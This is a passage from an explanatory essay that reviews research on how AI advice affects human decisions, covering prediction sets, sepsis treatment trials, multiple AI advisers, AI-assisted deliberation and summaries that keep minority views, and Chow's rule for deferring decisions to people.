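A list of answers includes the right one more often than the model's first choice is right. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) used three tasks: naming objects photographed from odd angles, naming the emotion in Reddit comments, and deciding what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to. The first two columns of this table come from the paper's models. The third divides the first by the second to show how often a person would have to pick the right answer, when it is on the list, to match the accuracy of the model's first choice.

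| Task | First choice right | Right answer in top three | Share a person must spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 88% |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 71% |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 93% |

On the emotion task, people who saw the top three labels were right only 55.4% of the time. When the list included the right label, they chose it in at most 59% of cases. They would have done better by always taking the model's first choice, but the researchers hid the order, so they couldn't tell which label that was. On the name task, the model alone also did better than people with help. On the photographs, people did better than the model whether or not they saw a list.

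Showing people several answers can leave them worse off than showing them one if they are worse judges than the model. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, in which people added to the AI's performance mainly on tasks they were already good at.

### Lists whose length depends on the case

A top-three list is always the same length, however sure the model is. A prediction set varies in length. It contains one answer when the model is confident and several when it isn't, and it comes with a guarantee:

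*probability that the set contains the true answer ≥ 1 − α*

Here α is the error rate the designer is willing to accept. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a system that reports, at 95% confidence, that a patient has disease B or disease D.

The usual method for building such sets is called conformal prediction. Suppose a hospital has records of 99 past patients with known diseases, and wants its sets to be right 95% of the time:

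1. For each past patient, it takes the probability that the model gave to the true disease and subtracts it from one. A high score means that the model was far off.
2. It puts the 99 scores in order and takes the 95th lowest, say 0.88.
3. For a new patient, it lists every disease that would score below 0.88, which means every disease to which the model gives a probability above 12%.

If the model gives a new patient 55% for B, 30% for D, 10% for A and 5% for C, the set is B and D. If it gives B 92%, the set is just B. The guarantee holds because a new patient's score, if the patient comes from the same population, is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among the old scores, and 95 of those positions put the true disease in the set.

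The guarantee holds on average across all patients. Cresswell and colleagues warn that it may not hold for particular groups, such as the cases with the largest sets, where a doctor most needs help. The guarantee also requires past cases with known answers, which hiring rarely provides.

Cresswell and colleagues tested these sets on 450 people, with 50 in each combination of task and type of help. They matched the sets to the top-three lists so that both contained the right answer about equally often. People with prediction sets were more accurate than people with top-three lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. But the sets held only 1.7 to 2.5 labels on average, and they helped most when they held one. In a follow-up on the emotion task, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9% when the average set size rose from 2.49 labels to 2.77. Much of the benefit therefore seems to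 have come from showing fewer answers.

Nobody in the experiment saw only the model's first choice, so the experiment can't show whether several answers are better than one. Later work has not settled how people should use a set of answers either, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls the best way to use one "underdefined". A doctor who reads "B or D" can't tell whether the model gave B twice the probability of D or only slightly more. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) looks for the decision with the lowest expected loss in the worst case that the guarantee allows. Few doctors could calculate this at the bedside without a computer.

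Some systems also forbid the person from choosing anything outside the set. This prevents some mistakes but causes others when the set leaves out the correct answer the person would have chosen. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes research on this trade-off.

### One treatment, several treatments, or treatments to avoid

A recent medical trial compared showing doctors several answers with showing them one. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI system that advises on treating sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The system advises doctors on how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor medication, which raises blood pressure, to give a patient to manage their blood pressure. Doctors often disagree about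 these amounts.

The system finds the 100 most similar cases in past records, groups them by the treatment that followed, and calculates what share of each group died in hospital. It recommends the treatment with the lowest share of deaths. The twelve possible treatments combine four ways of managing fluid with three levels of vasopressors.

The researchers first compared the system's recommendations with what doctors had done for 6,928 patients whose records it had not been trained on. Because nobody can observe how a patient would have fared under a treatment she didn't get, they used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to periods when the doctor did what the system would have recommended. The score combines survival with changes in the severity of the illness. A positive number in the table favours the AI.

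| Patients | AI's score minus doctors' score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.97 | 1.22 to 4.61 |
| Severe illness | 2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |
| Widely differing treatments looked viable | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
| Many treatments looked viable | −1.70 | −4.97 to 3.72 |
| Abnormal results in several organ systems | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |

The AI's overall advantage disappeared in three of the four kinds of complex case, though the intervals are wide and the doctors were not clearly better there either. Compared with other patients, the drop was significant where viable treatments differed widely and where several organ systems gave abnormal results, but not where there were many viable treatments. Severe illness made almost no difference, so conflicting signs seem to cause the system more trouble than severe illness does. In earlier work, doctors had told the researchers that they most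 wanted help with complex cases. The advice therefore weakens where doctors most want it, which may be a reason for the system to withhold it in those cases.

The researchers then ran a preregistered trial with 228 American critical care physicians. Each physician decided on four to six complex cases based on real patients, with AI advice on all but one. Some physicians saw a single recommended treatment, others saw two or three options to consider, and the rest saw one to three options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand without seeing the AI's output. A decision counted as optimal if the physician chose a top-rated treatment.

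| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three types of advice differed significantly from no advice, although the single recommendation came close (p = 0.077). The single recommendation did significantly better than advice on which options to avoid (p = 0.002), but its lead over advice on which options to consider could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The trial therefore does not prove that one answer is better than several. But it also showed no sign that the less prescriptive formats protected physicians from bad advice, which the researchers had expected them to do.

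Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself. Sivaraman and colleagues attribute this to "advice adaptation", in which a physician moves towards the advice without fully accepting it. For example, if the system recommends one vasopressor and more than a litre of fluid, she might give only the fluid. The researchers called a plan "adjacent" if it was one step away from the recommended plan. Physicians chose an adjacent plan 39% of the time when the recommendation was poor, compared with 26% without AI, but only 21% of the time when it was good, compared with 49% without AI. The difference between these two shifts was highly significant, although the increase under poor advice alone was not (p = 0.09). Under poor advice, adjacent plans were also far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

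Physicians who saw an AI's list of treatments to consider picked one from it 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the same treatments without AI. They did so about as often whether the list was good or poor, which suggests they chose from it without thinking harder about the patient. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Lists of treatments to avoid sometimes discouraged physicians from choosing good ones, and 23 participants said they would rather see what to do than what not to do.

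Advice adaptation is a plausible explanation, but it comes from a secondary analysis of six cases, and the result may depend on where the best treatments lay in those cases. Only seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder or reassess the patient, and five of them had seen the single recommendation. Expert ratings are also only a substitute for patients' survival. Adaptation also requires options between accepting and rejecting the advice. A doctor can follow half of a treatment plan, and a manager can offer less than a recommended salary, but a choice between two job candidates has no middle option.

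An AI system can give a decision-maker more information without giving more answers. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), 25 physicians thought aloud as they worked through complex sepsis cases with different AI displays. Some displays highlighted unusual features of the patient or showed what other doctors had done. Different kinds of information influenced the physicians' reasoning in different ways, which a count of accepted and rejected recommendations would not show.

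### Evidence for and against each option

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a design that need not recommend anything. In "evaluative AI", the person names a hypothesis and the system supplies the evidence for and against it. The system may filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the person decides which to examine. A manager who leans towards candidate B could ask what counts for and against B, and then what favours B over C. The design is meant to help her rely on the evidence instead of a recommendation.

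Experiments on this approach have had mixed results. In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), people who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions than people who saw a recommendation or only an explanation. They relied less on the AI but rejected its good advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions. Its participants engaged little with the evidence and thought much like people who use ordinary AI advice.

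The second result undermines the idea that people will think harder just because a system withholds its recommendation. They can skim a table of pros and cons as easily as they can accept an answer. People also have to weigh the evidence, and the groups that chose a host city in an earlier experiment often made mistakes when they did so.

### Adding a second adviser

In Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), *Does More Advice Help?*, people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI recommendation. In the first two experiments, with 428 and 516 participants, some people also saw a second opinion on every review. They followed the AI's wrong advice less often but rejected its right advice more often. In the first experiment, they took longer and felt more confident when they were right, but their accuracy did not change significantly. The results were similar whether the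 researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI.

Lu and colleagues think one reason is that the second opinion often disagreed with the AI when the AI was right. In a third experiment, 336 participants could ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Those who asked at least once followed less of the AI's wrong advice without rejecting more of its right advice, but only where the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. This suggests that a second adviser is more useful on request, although people who ask for help may differ from those who don't. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing those who asked with similar people who never saw a second opinion.

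Several advisers can help a person more than one does, as long as there aren't too many. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people one, three or five AI advisers. Each person made 50 predictions about whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. Every adviser was right in exactly 70% of cases, and people gave their own answer before seeing any advice.

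With three advisers instead of one, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for predictions about incomes, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% for predictions about dating. The extra advisers had no clear effect on predictions of reoffending, and five advisers did not significantly beat one on any task. Part of the gain may come from a majority of three advisers being more accurate than a single adviser.

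People also responded strongly to agreement among the AIs. On incomes, when all three advisers agreed and were right, people who had given the wrong answer switched 90% of the time. When all three were wrong, people who had given the right answer kept it only 21% of the time. When one adviser dissented, these figures were 46% and 60%. A single dissenting AI therefore made people more willing to keep their own answer, whether or not it was right. When five advisers split three to two, people had to read five explanations and were no more accurate afterward than before. Advisers probably split more often on hard cases, so the split itself may not be the reason accuracy didn't improve.

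### Experts with two AI teammates

Quiz players made much better use of conflicting advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AIs, each with an explanation and a confidence score, before giving a final answer.

| Answer | Correct |
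|---|---|
| Team before seeing the AIs | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two AIs, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team after seeing both AIs | 81.7% |

The teams did better than someone would have who always knew which AI to believe. They kept their own correct answers 98% of the time and occasionally worked out an answer that neither they nor the AIs had proposed.

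Several features of the tournament helped the teams. The players were experts, and the organisers wrote the questions so that people and AIs would have different weaknesses. Teams also gained experience with the AIs over several rounds. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at the start of the tournament and 75% by the end. A manager who uses a hiring tool twice a year has little chance to develop that skill.

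Teams that based their choice on the AIs' confidence scores were right only 52% of the time. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were more useful, and made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

Agreement could still mislead the teams. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. Because models' errors overlap, two AIs are more likely than two independent experts to give the same wrong answer. The study was observational and had no teams with just one AI, so it can't show how much the second one added.

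Commercial products already offer something similar. Tsuchiya and Baba mention TeamAI, a workspace that sends one prompt to several language models and shows their answers side by side, for tasks such as creative writing and coding. But they tested their own interface, which presented the advisers one after another, and Gor and colleagues built theirs for the tournament, so neither study shows whether TeamAI would improve decisions.

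### Arguing with the AI

All these designs leave the person to resolve the disagreement alone. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built a system that talks the disagreement through with the person. In their experiment, people predicted whether applicants would get into a graduate programme. They first stated how much each part of an application, such as grades or recommendation letters, raised or lowered the applicant's chances. The system then showed its own estimates, pointed out large differences and invited discussion.

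The AI can change its view as well. It averages its own estimate with the person's, and gives more weight to the person when her argument is strong or its own prediction is uncertain:

*new estimate = [(1 − U) × AI's estimate + S × person's estimate] / (1 − U + S)*

U is the AI's uncertainty, from 0 to 1, and S is its rating of the person's argument. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 20 points to the chance of admission, and the person estimates that they add 5. If U is 0.2 and S is 0.4, the AI's estimate counts for two thirds and the person's for one third, so the new estimate is 15 points.

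In the study, 153 participants each judged four applicants. Those who discussed the case with the AI were right 59.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who saw a recommendation with an explanation, but they were not significantly more accurate than people who worked alone. The discussion group followed 47% of the AI's wrong advice, compared with 65% in the explanation group, and did not reject significantly more of its correct advice. Some also noticed that the AI favoured American applicants over Asian ones.

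The researchers had chosen hard cases on which the AI was right only half the time. When an AI is wrong that often, almost anything that makes people keep their own answers will reduce over-reliance, and the discussion group did mostly keep theirs. The experiment does not show whether discussion would help people accept advice from a good AI. Discussion was also slower. The median decision took 236 seconds with discussion, 33 with an explained recommendation and 23 alone. People in the discussion group trusted the AI less than those in the explanation group, and were less satisfied than people who had no AI at all.

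An assistant may also provoke thought by openly taking sides. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with the help of versions of GPT-4o that had different political leanings. People with a partisan assistant performed better, engaged more and showed less bias in their evaluations than people with a neutral one, and the benefits were larger when the assistant's views opposed their own. But people underrated the help they got from biased assistants and overrated the help they got from neutral ones.

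These results support the idea that opposition makes people think, which Nemeth's devil's advocates did not achieve. But a single partisan assistant also improved performance, so the results don't show that people need several answers. When people had two assistants, with biases on either side of their own views, the reported benefit was that their opinion of the help matched how much it had helped them. The gain over a neutral assistant was in evaluating information, and it may not carry over to choosing a candidate or a treatment.

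### When to show more than one answer

The number of answers a tool shows should depend on the case. If a hiring tool scores two candidates almost equally, showing both lets the manager know which candidates to compare. Adding two weaker names when one candidate is far ahead gives her more to read and more chances to choose badly. The tool should also show what separates the candidates, such as a work sample that favours one and a reference that favours the other, because similar scores alone give her no reason to prefer either.

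She also needs some knowledge of her own. The quiz players could often tell which AI was right, while people who read Reddit comments often missed the right label even when it was on the screen. When the AI is clearly more accurate than the person, a list of answers mostly gives her a chance to pick a worse one. If she has information the software lacks, such as what the team's current projects require, a second option lets her apply that information.

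The extra time matters more as the number of decisions grows. A manager with one post to fill can easily spend four minutes arguing with an AI about the finalists. At the speeds Ma and colleagues measured, a recruiter who did the same for each of 200 applications would need about 11 hours more than with a single explained recommendation.

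## Keeping minority views in summaries and collective statements

A council that consults hundreds of residents can't read every reply before it votes, so officials or software condense the replies into a result, a summary or an agreed statement. A view that few people hold can be left out at that stage, even if everyone who holds it spoke up.

Suppose a town asks 100 residents whether to close its high street to cars. Of these, 55 want it closed all week, 30 want it closed only at weekends, and 15 want it left open.

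### How a minority disappears

The simplest record of the consultation is the most common answer, "close it all week", which leaves out what the other 45 people said. Much software learns from human judgements in the same way. Gordon, Patel and colleagues explain in *Jury Learning* (2022) that developers typically pay several people to label each example and then keep only the majority's label. In the set of social media comments they used, people disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was toxic. They also cite a toxicity classifier whose score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once researchers properly accounted for labels from outside the majority. On that scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

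An average can hide objectors completely, as it did with the hiring panel's scores. If an open street counts as 0, weekend closure as 1 and full closure as 2, the residents' average is 1.4. It would also be 1.4 if 40 people wanted full closure, 60 wanted weekend closure and nobody objected.

If a 200-word summary gave each view space in proportion to its support, the 15 objectors would get 30 words, enough to record that they object but hardly enough to explain why.

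Searching for a statement that most people accept removes disagreement by design. All 100 residents might endorse "the high street should be safe and pleasant", but that doesn't help the council decide about cars. Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen residents study an issue and make recommendations, often send policy-makers only the proposals that more than 75% of members support, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026). If everyone who wants full closure would also accept closure at weekends, the weekend plan has 85% support and goes forward, and the recommendation need not mention the other 15 residents.

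### Why the reasons for dissent matter

The 15 objectors might be wrong about a fact. For example, they might believe that the plan would keep out ambulances, when the plan exempts ambulances. The council can correct that mistake, and it loses little by going ahead.

They might instead have their facts right but care more about driving to the shops than about a quieter street. Outvoting them then decides what the town will do but doesn't show they made an error.

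Or they might live beside the only alternative route and know that it floods every winter. In that case the other 85 may be making the mistake, and the minority has the fact that would change their minds, as member X did in the hidden profile.

The council can see from the split of 55, 30 and 15 that a minority exists, but the split is the same in every case. The council needs the minority's reasons to decide whether to correct a misunderstanding, make a concession or send someone to look at the road.

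### Reporting the distribution and choosing a jury

The easiest remedy is to publish the full split of opinion, as a hiring panel could look at all three members' scores instead of their average. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts systems that write one consensus statement with Polis, consultation software that groups participants by how they vote so organisers can see where opinion divides.

Gordon and colleagues object that a distribution shows how many people disagree but not who they are or why. Someone moderating a forum for gay and transgender people may want to know what those readers think of a comment, not what 60% of the public thinks. Jury learning lets the moderator choose whose judgements count:

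1. The software learns from past labels how each individual labeller tends to judge comments. The dataset had 17,280 labellers and 107,620 comments.
2. The moderator describes the people who should fill 12 seats, for example six women and six men, or four people from the group that a comment is about.
3. The software picks labellers at random who fit the description, predicts how each would judge a new comment, and combines the 12 predictions.
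4. It repeats this with many juries that fit the same description, reports the verdict of the median jury, and shows how often the juries disagreed.

In one sample output, 8 of 12 jurors call a comment toxic, and so do 85% of the juries that fit the description. The software can also find the smallest change to the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict, so the moderator can see whose inclusion the result depends on.

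When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries, they gave non-white people 2.9 times their share of the original dataset, and non-binary people 31.5 times theirs. These juries changed the classification of 14% of comments. The result can't show that the new classifications were better, because people disagree about which ones are right.

The jurors take no part, because the software predicts their judgements. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, its predictions of individual judgements were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one answer for everybody. The jury's majority still overrides its minority. A moderator who wants a particular verdict could look for a jury that delivers it, although the description of the jury would leave a record of that choice.

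### Writing a minority report

A minority report records an objection in the objectors' own words without changing the majority's decision. After the vote, the people who lost write what they would have decided and why, and the council receives their text with the main recommendation. Appeal court judges do something similar when they publish dissenting opinions.

The report is most useful if it separates claims the council can check from preferences it has to weigh. For example, an engineer could check in an afternoon the claim that the river road flooded in each of the last four winters. A written reply from the majority would then show whether anyone had answered the point. If a language model drafts the report, the objectors should be able to correct it, since a paraphrase can lose the detail that made the objection worth keeping.

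A minority report suits a hiring panel or a committee better than a large consultation. Thousands of respondents may raise hundreds of distinct objections, and the council again needs someone to decide which to print.

### Several statements in proportion to their support

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, propose a rule for that decision. Their system produces a slate of several statements instead of one, and each statement stands for an equal share of the participants. With n people and k statements, the share is

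*n / k*

When k statements represent n people, a group of at least n/k people has a claim to a statement if its members agree closely enough for one statement to suit them all. Fish and colleagues call the full condition balanced justified representation. It requires that each person be assigned to one statement, with the same number of people per statement up to rounding. The condition is violated if a group of at least n/k people would all rate some possible statement at or above a certain level, but each of them is assigned a statement they rate below that level.

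With 100 residents and five statements, the share is 20, so the groups of 55 and 30 qualify but the group of 15 doesn't. With seven statements, the share falls to about 14.3, and the group of 15 also qualifies.

The procedure for building the slate is short. The system looks for the statement that about n/k of the remaining people would all rate most highly, judging it by the least satisfied person among them. It adds the statement to the slate, sets those people aside as represented, and repeats with everyone else. If everyone on the same side of the high street question holds exactly the same view, it might go like this:

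| View | People | With five statements | With seven statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed all week | 55 | 2 statements, for 40 people | 3 statements, for 44 people |
| Closed at weekends | 30 | 1 statement, for 20 people | 2 statements, for 28 people |
| Left open | 15 | None of their own | 1 statement, for 14 people |
| People left over | | 40 people share 2 statements | 14 people share 1 statement |

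With five statements, the 15 objectors are among the 40 people left over. They can get a statement only by sharing it with at least five people who want some kind of closure, so it will probably be a compromise. With seven statements, 14 of the 15 get one that fits them exactly. The formal guarantee is weaker, because it requires only that at least one member of the group be well served.

The number of statements therefore determines which minorities are guaranteed one, and an official could set that number without thinking of it as a political choice. Agreement within the group matters too. If five of the 15 objectors are worried about ambulances, five like to drive and five know about the flooding, one statement may not suit them all. To guarantee a statement to a group of five, the slate would need 20 statements.

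Allocating statements in proportion to each group's size also keeps a small group from looking like half the town. A sequel, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), points out that a slate with one statement for a proposal and one against gives both views equal space, even if few people hold one of them. In the seven-statement slate, the largest group has three statements, which may be identical, and the objectors have one.

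In this system, a language model writes candidate statements and predicts from people's survey answers how they would rate a statement they haven't seen. GPT-4o's predictions were off by 0.93 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, and they put pairs of differing ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the model does both tasks perfectly, so in practice the guarantee is a target.

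In a trial, 100 US residents answered questions about abortion policy, and the system produced five statements from their answers. A second sample of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers then matched each statement to 20 of them. In this second sample, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". This is a good result on a divisive subject, but with only five statements, a group of fewer than 20 people has no guarantee of being represented. The trial also measured only how well people felt the statements represented them, not whether the statements would help a legislature decide.

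Protecting small minorities also takes more work. In a national consultation, a model can't read everyone's answers at once. Fish and colleagues prove that a random sample is enough if people's opinions have some underlying structure. The sample needn't grow with the population, but their bound on its size rises with at least the fourth power of the number of statements, so going from five statements to seven raises it almost fourfold.

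### The Habermas Machine

Many organisations want one statement, not seven. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that writes one. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and they ran experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK, usually in groups of five. Each group discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

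1. **Drafting.** Each member privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. A simulated election, in which all members count equally, selects the drafts to show.
2. **Ranking.** The members rank these drafts themselves, and the winner becomes the group's first statement.
3. **Critique.** Each member privately writes what is wrong or missing. The system drafts revised statements that take account of the critiques, and the members rank those as well. They finish by choosing between the first statement and the revised one.

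In one experiment, a sixth participant, who received some training and a bonus for winning, acted as a human mediator and also wrote a statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters thought the machine captured the majority's view better than the human mediators did, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view.

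To measure how much the minority counted, Tessler and colleagues converted each opinion and each statement into a position on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then looked for the weight w that best explained where the statements fell:

*position of statement = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position*

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Minority views had a weight (w) of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their share, and 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques. On a scale where the majority's position is +1 and the minority's is −1, the critiques would move the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, closer to the minority but still on the majority's side. Members preferred the revised statement in 64% to 68% of cases. In a separate experiment with 245 people, revisions based on the critiques ranked higher than revisions made without them,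 so people were not just choosing the version they had seen last.

The participants' opinions moved in the other direction, shifting towards the majority's position on average. When a group disagreed at the start, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. In one set of experiments, the share of groups in complete agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change when people only read and rated one another's opinions.

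The weight of 0.36 shows that the minority influenced the wording, but it is weak evidence that a reader would learn what the minority thinks. A vague compromise that hides the disagreement could have the same weight as a statement that describes both positions.

### Criticism and attempts to improve on it

Critics have questioned both the machine's goal and how the researchers judged it. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* describes a reply by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who argue that participants may have trusted the statements because the AI seemed objective, and that they may have done so because they misunderstood how it ranks and selects drafts. The participants did know that an algorithm wrote the statements. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the system gives people a secondary role in their own deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI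 Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus. It concludes that, besides endorsing a statement, people must be able to trace how the system used their words and to contest it.

Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this when they wrote that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of a "settled disagreement" without sharing every view in it. The later paper *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as whatever participants accept for the purposes of the conversation, and suggests that the machine could also point out legitimate differences for a later vote or negotiation. That would keep the disagreement visible, but the published experiments rewarded the machine for writing statements that participants endorsed, and participants may well be less likely to endorse a statement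 that dwells on differences.

The original team repeated its main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. The evidence from human participants still seems to rest on that team's own experiments. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) rebuilt the method with a small open model, Gemma 2 9B, and calculated how badly each statement fitted the person it represented worst, where a lower score is better. The score was 15.5 with one draft to choose from and 15.6 with 50, so more drafts didn't help the worst-represented person. The test involved no human participants and used a model with different training, so it is weak evidence of how the original would perform.

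A different voting rule might do more. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes a rule for the machine's selection of a draft that guarantees minority groups influence the outcome and can avoid the statements they disagree with most. In the high street example, the 15 objectors might be able to block a statement that calls the closure uncontroversial, though they couldn't get a statement opposing the closure selected.

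### What AI summaries leave out

Governments already use language models to sort replies to consultations, so it matters how well the models handle unusual replies. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers had 4,500 people write an opinion and rate a summary, then used the ratings to train a small model that scores, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion.

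Researchers gathered 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented these self-described minorities less well than everyone else. The gap in scores was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.05 to 0.1 on such scores.

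People don't always know whether their view is rare. One person who claimed to be in the minority had written that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and that more data was needed, which many others also thought. So the researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as the idea that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. These scored 0.03 lower than other opinions on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. The two methods picked out almost entirely different people, but both groups' opinions scored lower. When the researchers picked opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the small size of the groups doesn't explain the lower scores.

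These gaps are consistent, but an average can't show how many views a summary left out entirely. The scoring model is also imperfect. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48, well above the next-best model's 0.20, but it may be least reliable for the unusual opinions that matter here.

A summary can also misstate a view it includes. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes speakers whom a summary omits from those whose positions it misstates. It warns that models use material in the middle of a long text less effectively, so a speaker's place in the debate could affect whether a summary includes her. In the study of 18 models, however, the order of the opinions made no meaningful difference.

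Better instructions may help models keep minority views in summaries. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) draws on a finding from psychology that people reason better about "15 out of 100" than about abstract probabilities. Prompts that framed opinions as frequencies made the models' summaries fairer, especially with larger models.

Having a model generate the minority's view is a poor substitute for collecting it. When US agencies propose a rule, anyone may comment, and some researchers have suggested using language models in that process. *DOCKET* (2026) compared model-written comments with real ones from businesses, unions, law firms and individuals. It found that 60% of the models' claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's claims, and that only 0.8% of the models' claims drew on experience. Models standing in for the town's residents could probably object that the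 council gave too little notice, but would be unlikely to mention that the river road floods.

The British government's Consult tool finds themes in consultation replies. Officials approve or edit the list of themes, and the tool then assigns each reply to them. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports a test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of the replies. The tool scored 0.76 out of 1 on a measure that falls when it assigns a wrong theme or misses a right one, and its errors had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes. This is reassuring about common themes, but a tool could miss every reply about a concern that few people raised and still rank the top ten themes correctly.

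### Whether a preserved minority view changes a decision

No study described here showed that a minority view in a summary or statement changed a later decision. Tessler and colleagues measured statements and opinions, Fish and colleagues measured how well people felt represented, and the studies of summaries examined only the text.

Such documents do reach decision-makers. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* credits Consult with speeding up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, after the tool sorted more than 50,000 replies in about two hours. The publication does not indicate whether any uncommon reply affected the outcome.

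In the virtual citizens' assembly, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51% after the discussions, so a minority position became a narrow majority. But the assembly had no decision to make, and Tessler and colleagues described this analysis as exploratory. They also can't tell whether people changed their minds because the statements had preserved the minority view.

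Experiments with individuals come a little closer. After their experiment with dissenting AI advisers, Tsuchiya and Baba recommend that panels of such advisers show minority views as well as the consensus. They also warn that anyone can create a false majority by running many copies of one system. But their dissenters were programs, not people whose views a summary had preserved. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which people chose to review more of the contentious cases themselves when they saw arguments for the competing labels, supposedly from an AI, instead of only the distribution of labels.

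Researchers could directly test how including the minority's reasons affects decisions by giving some councillors or panel members a summary with those reasons and others the same summary without them. The researchers would need to use questions where they already know which side is right. They would also need cases where the minority is mistaken as well as cases where it knows something the majority doesn't, because a summary that makes every objection persuasive could lead to worse decisions.

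## Rules for deciding when the system should not recommend

A recommendation does harm when it is wrong and people would have judged better without it. A deferral rule must identify such cases before anyone knows the right answer. Many rules build on a calculation that C. K. Chow published in 1970, which weighs the harm of a mistake against the burden of passing the case on.

### Chow's rule

Chow studied machines that may decline to classify an item, an option engineers call a reject option. According to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a right answer usually carries no penalty, a mistake carries the largest, and a rejection falls in between. If the penalty for a rejection were larger than for a mistake, the machine should always answer.

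Suppose a firm's software checks whether applicants meet the minimum requirements for a post. A mistake costs the firm 100 and a recruiter's review costs 5, in any unit. If the software's chance of being right is p, its answer costs (1 − p) × 100 on average. If recruiters never erred, hand-back would always cost 5, and the software should answer only when it was at least 95% likely to be right. In general, it should defer when

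*p < 1 − (cost of hand-back / cost of a mistake)*

But recruiters do make mistakes, and the more often they do, the fewer decisions the software should hand back to them. If they are wrong 8% of the time, handing back a decision costs 13 on average (5 for the review plus 8 for their mistakes), and the threshold drops to 87%. The software should then give an answer that is 90% likely to be right, since its average cost is 10, but leave the decision to a recruiter when its answer is only 80% likely to be right, since that would cost 20.

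The software only has to determine whether the probability that its recommendation is correct is above or below a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which handing a decision back is a fifth as bad as making a mistake. The threshold is then 80%, and it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 88% or above 96%.

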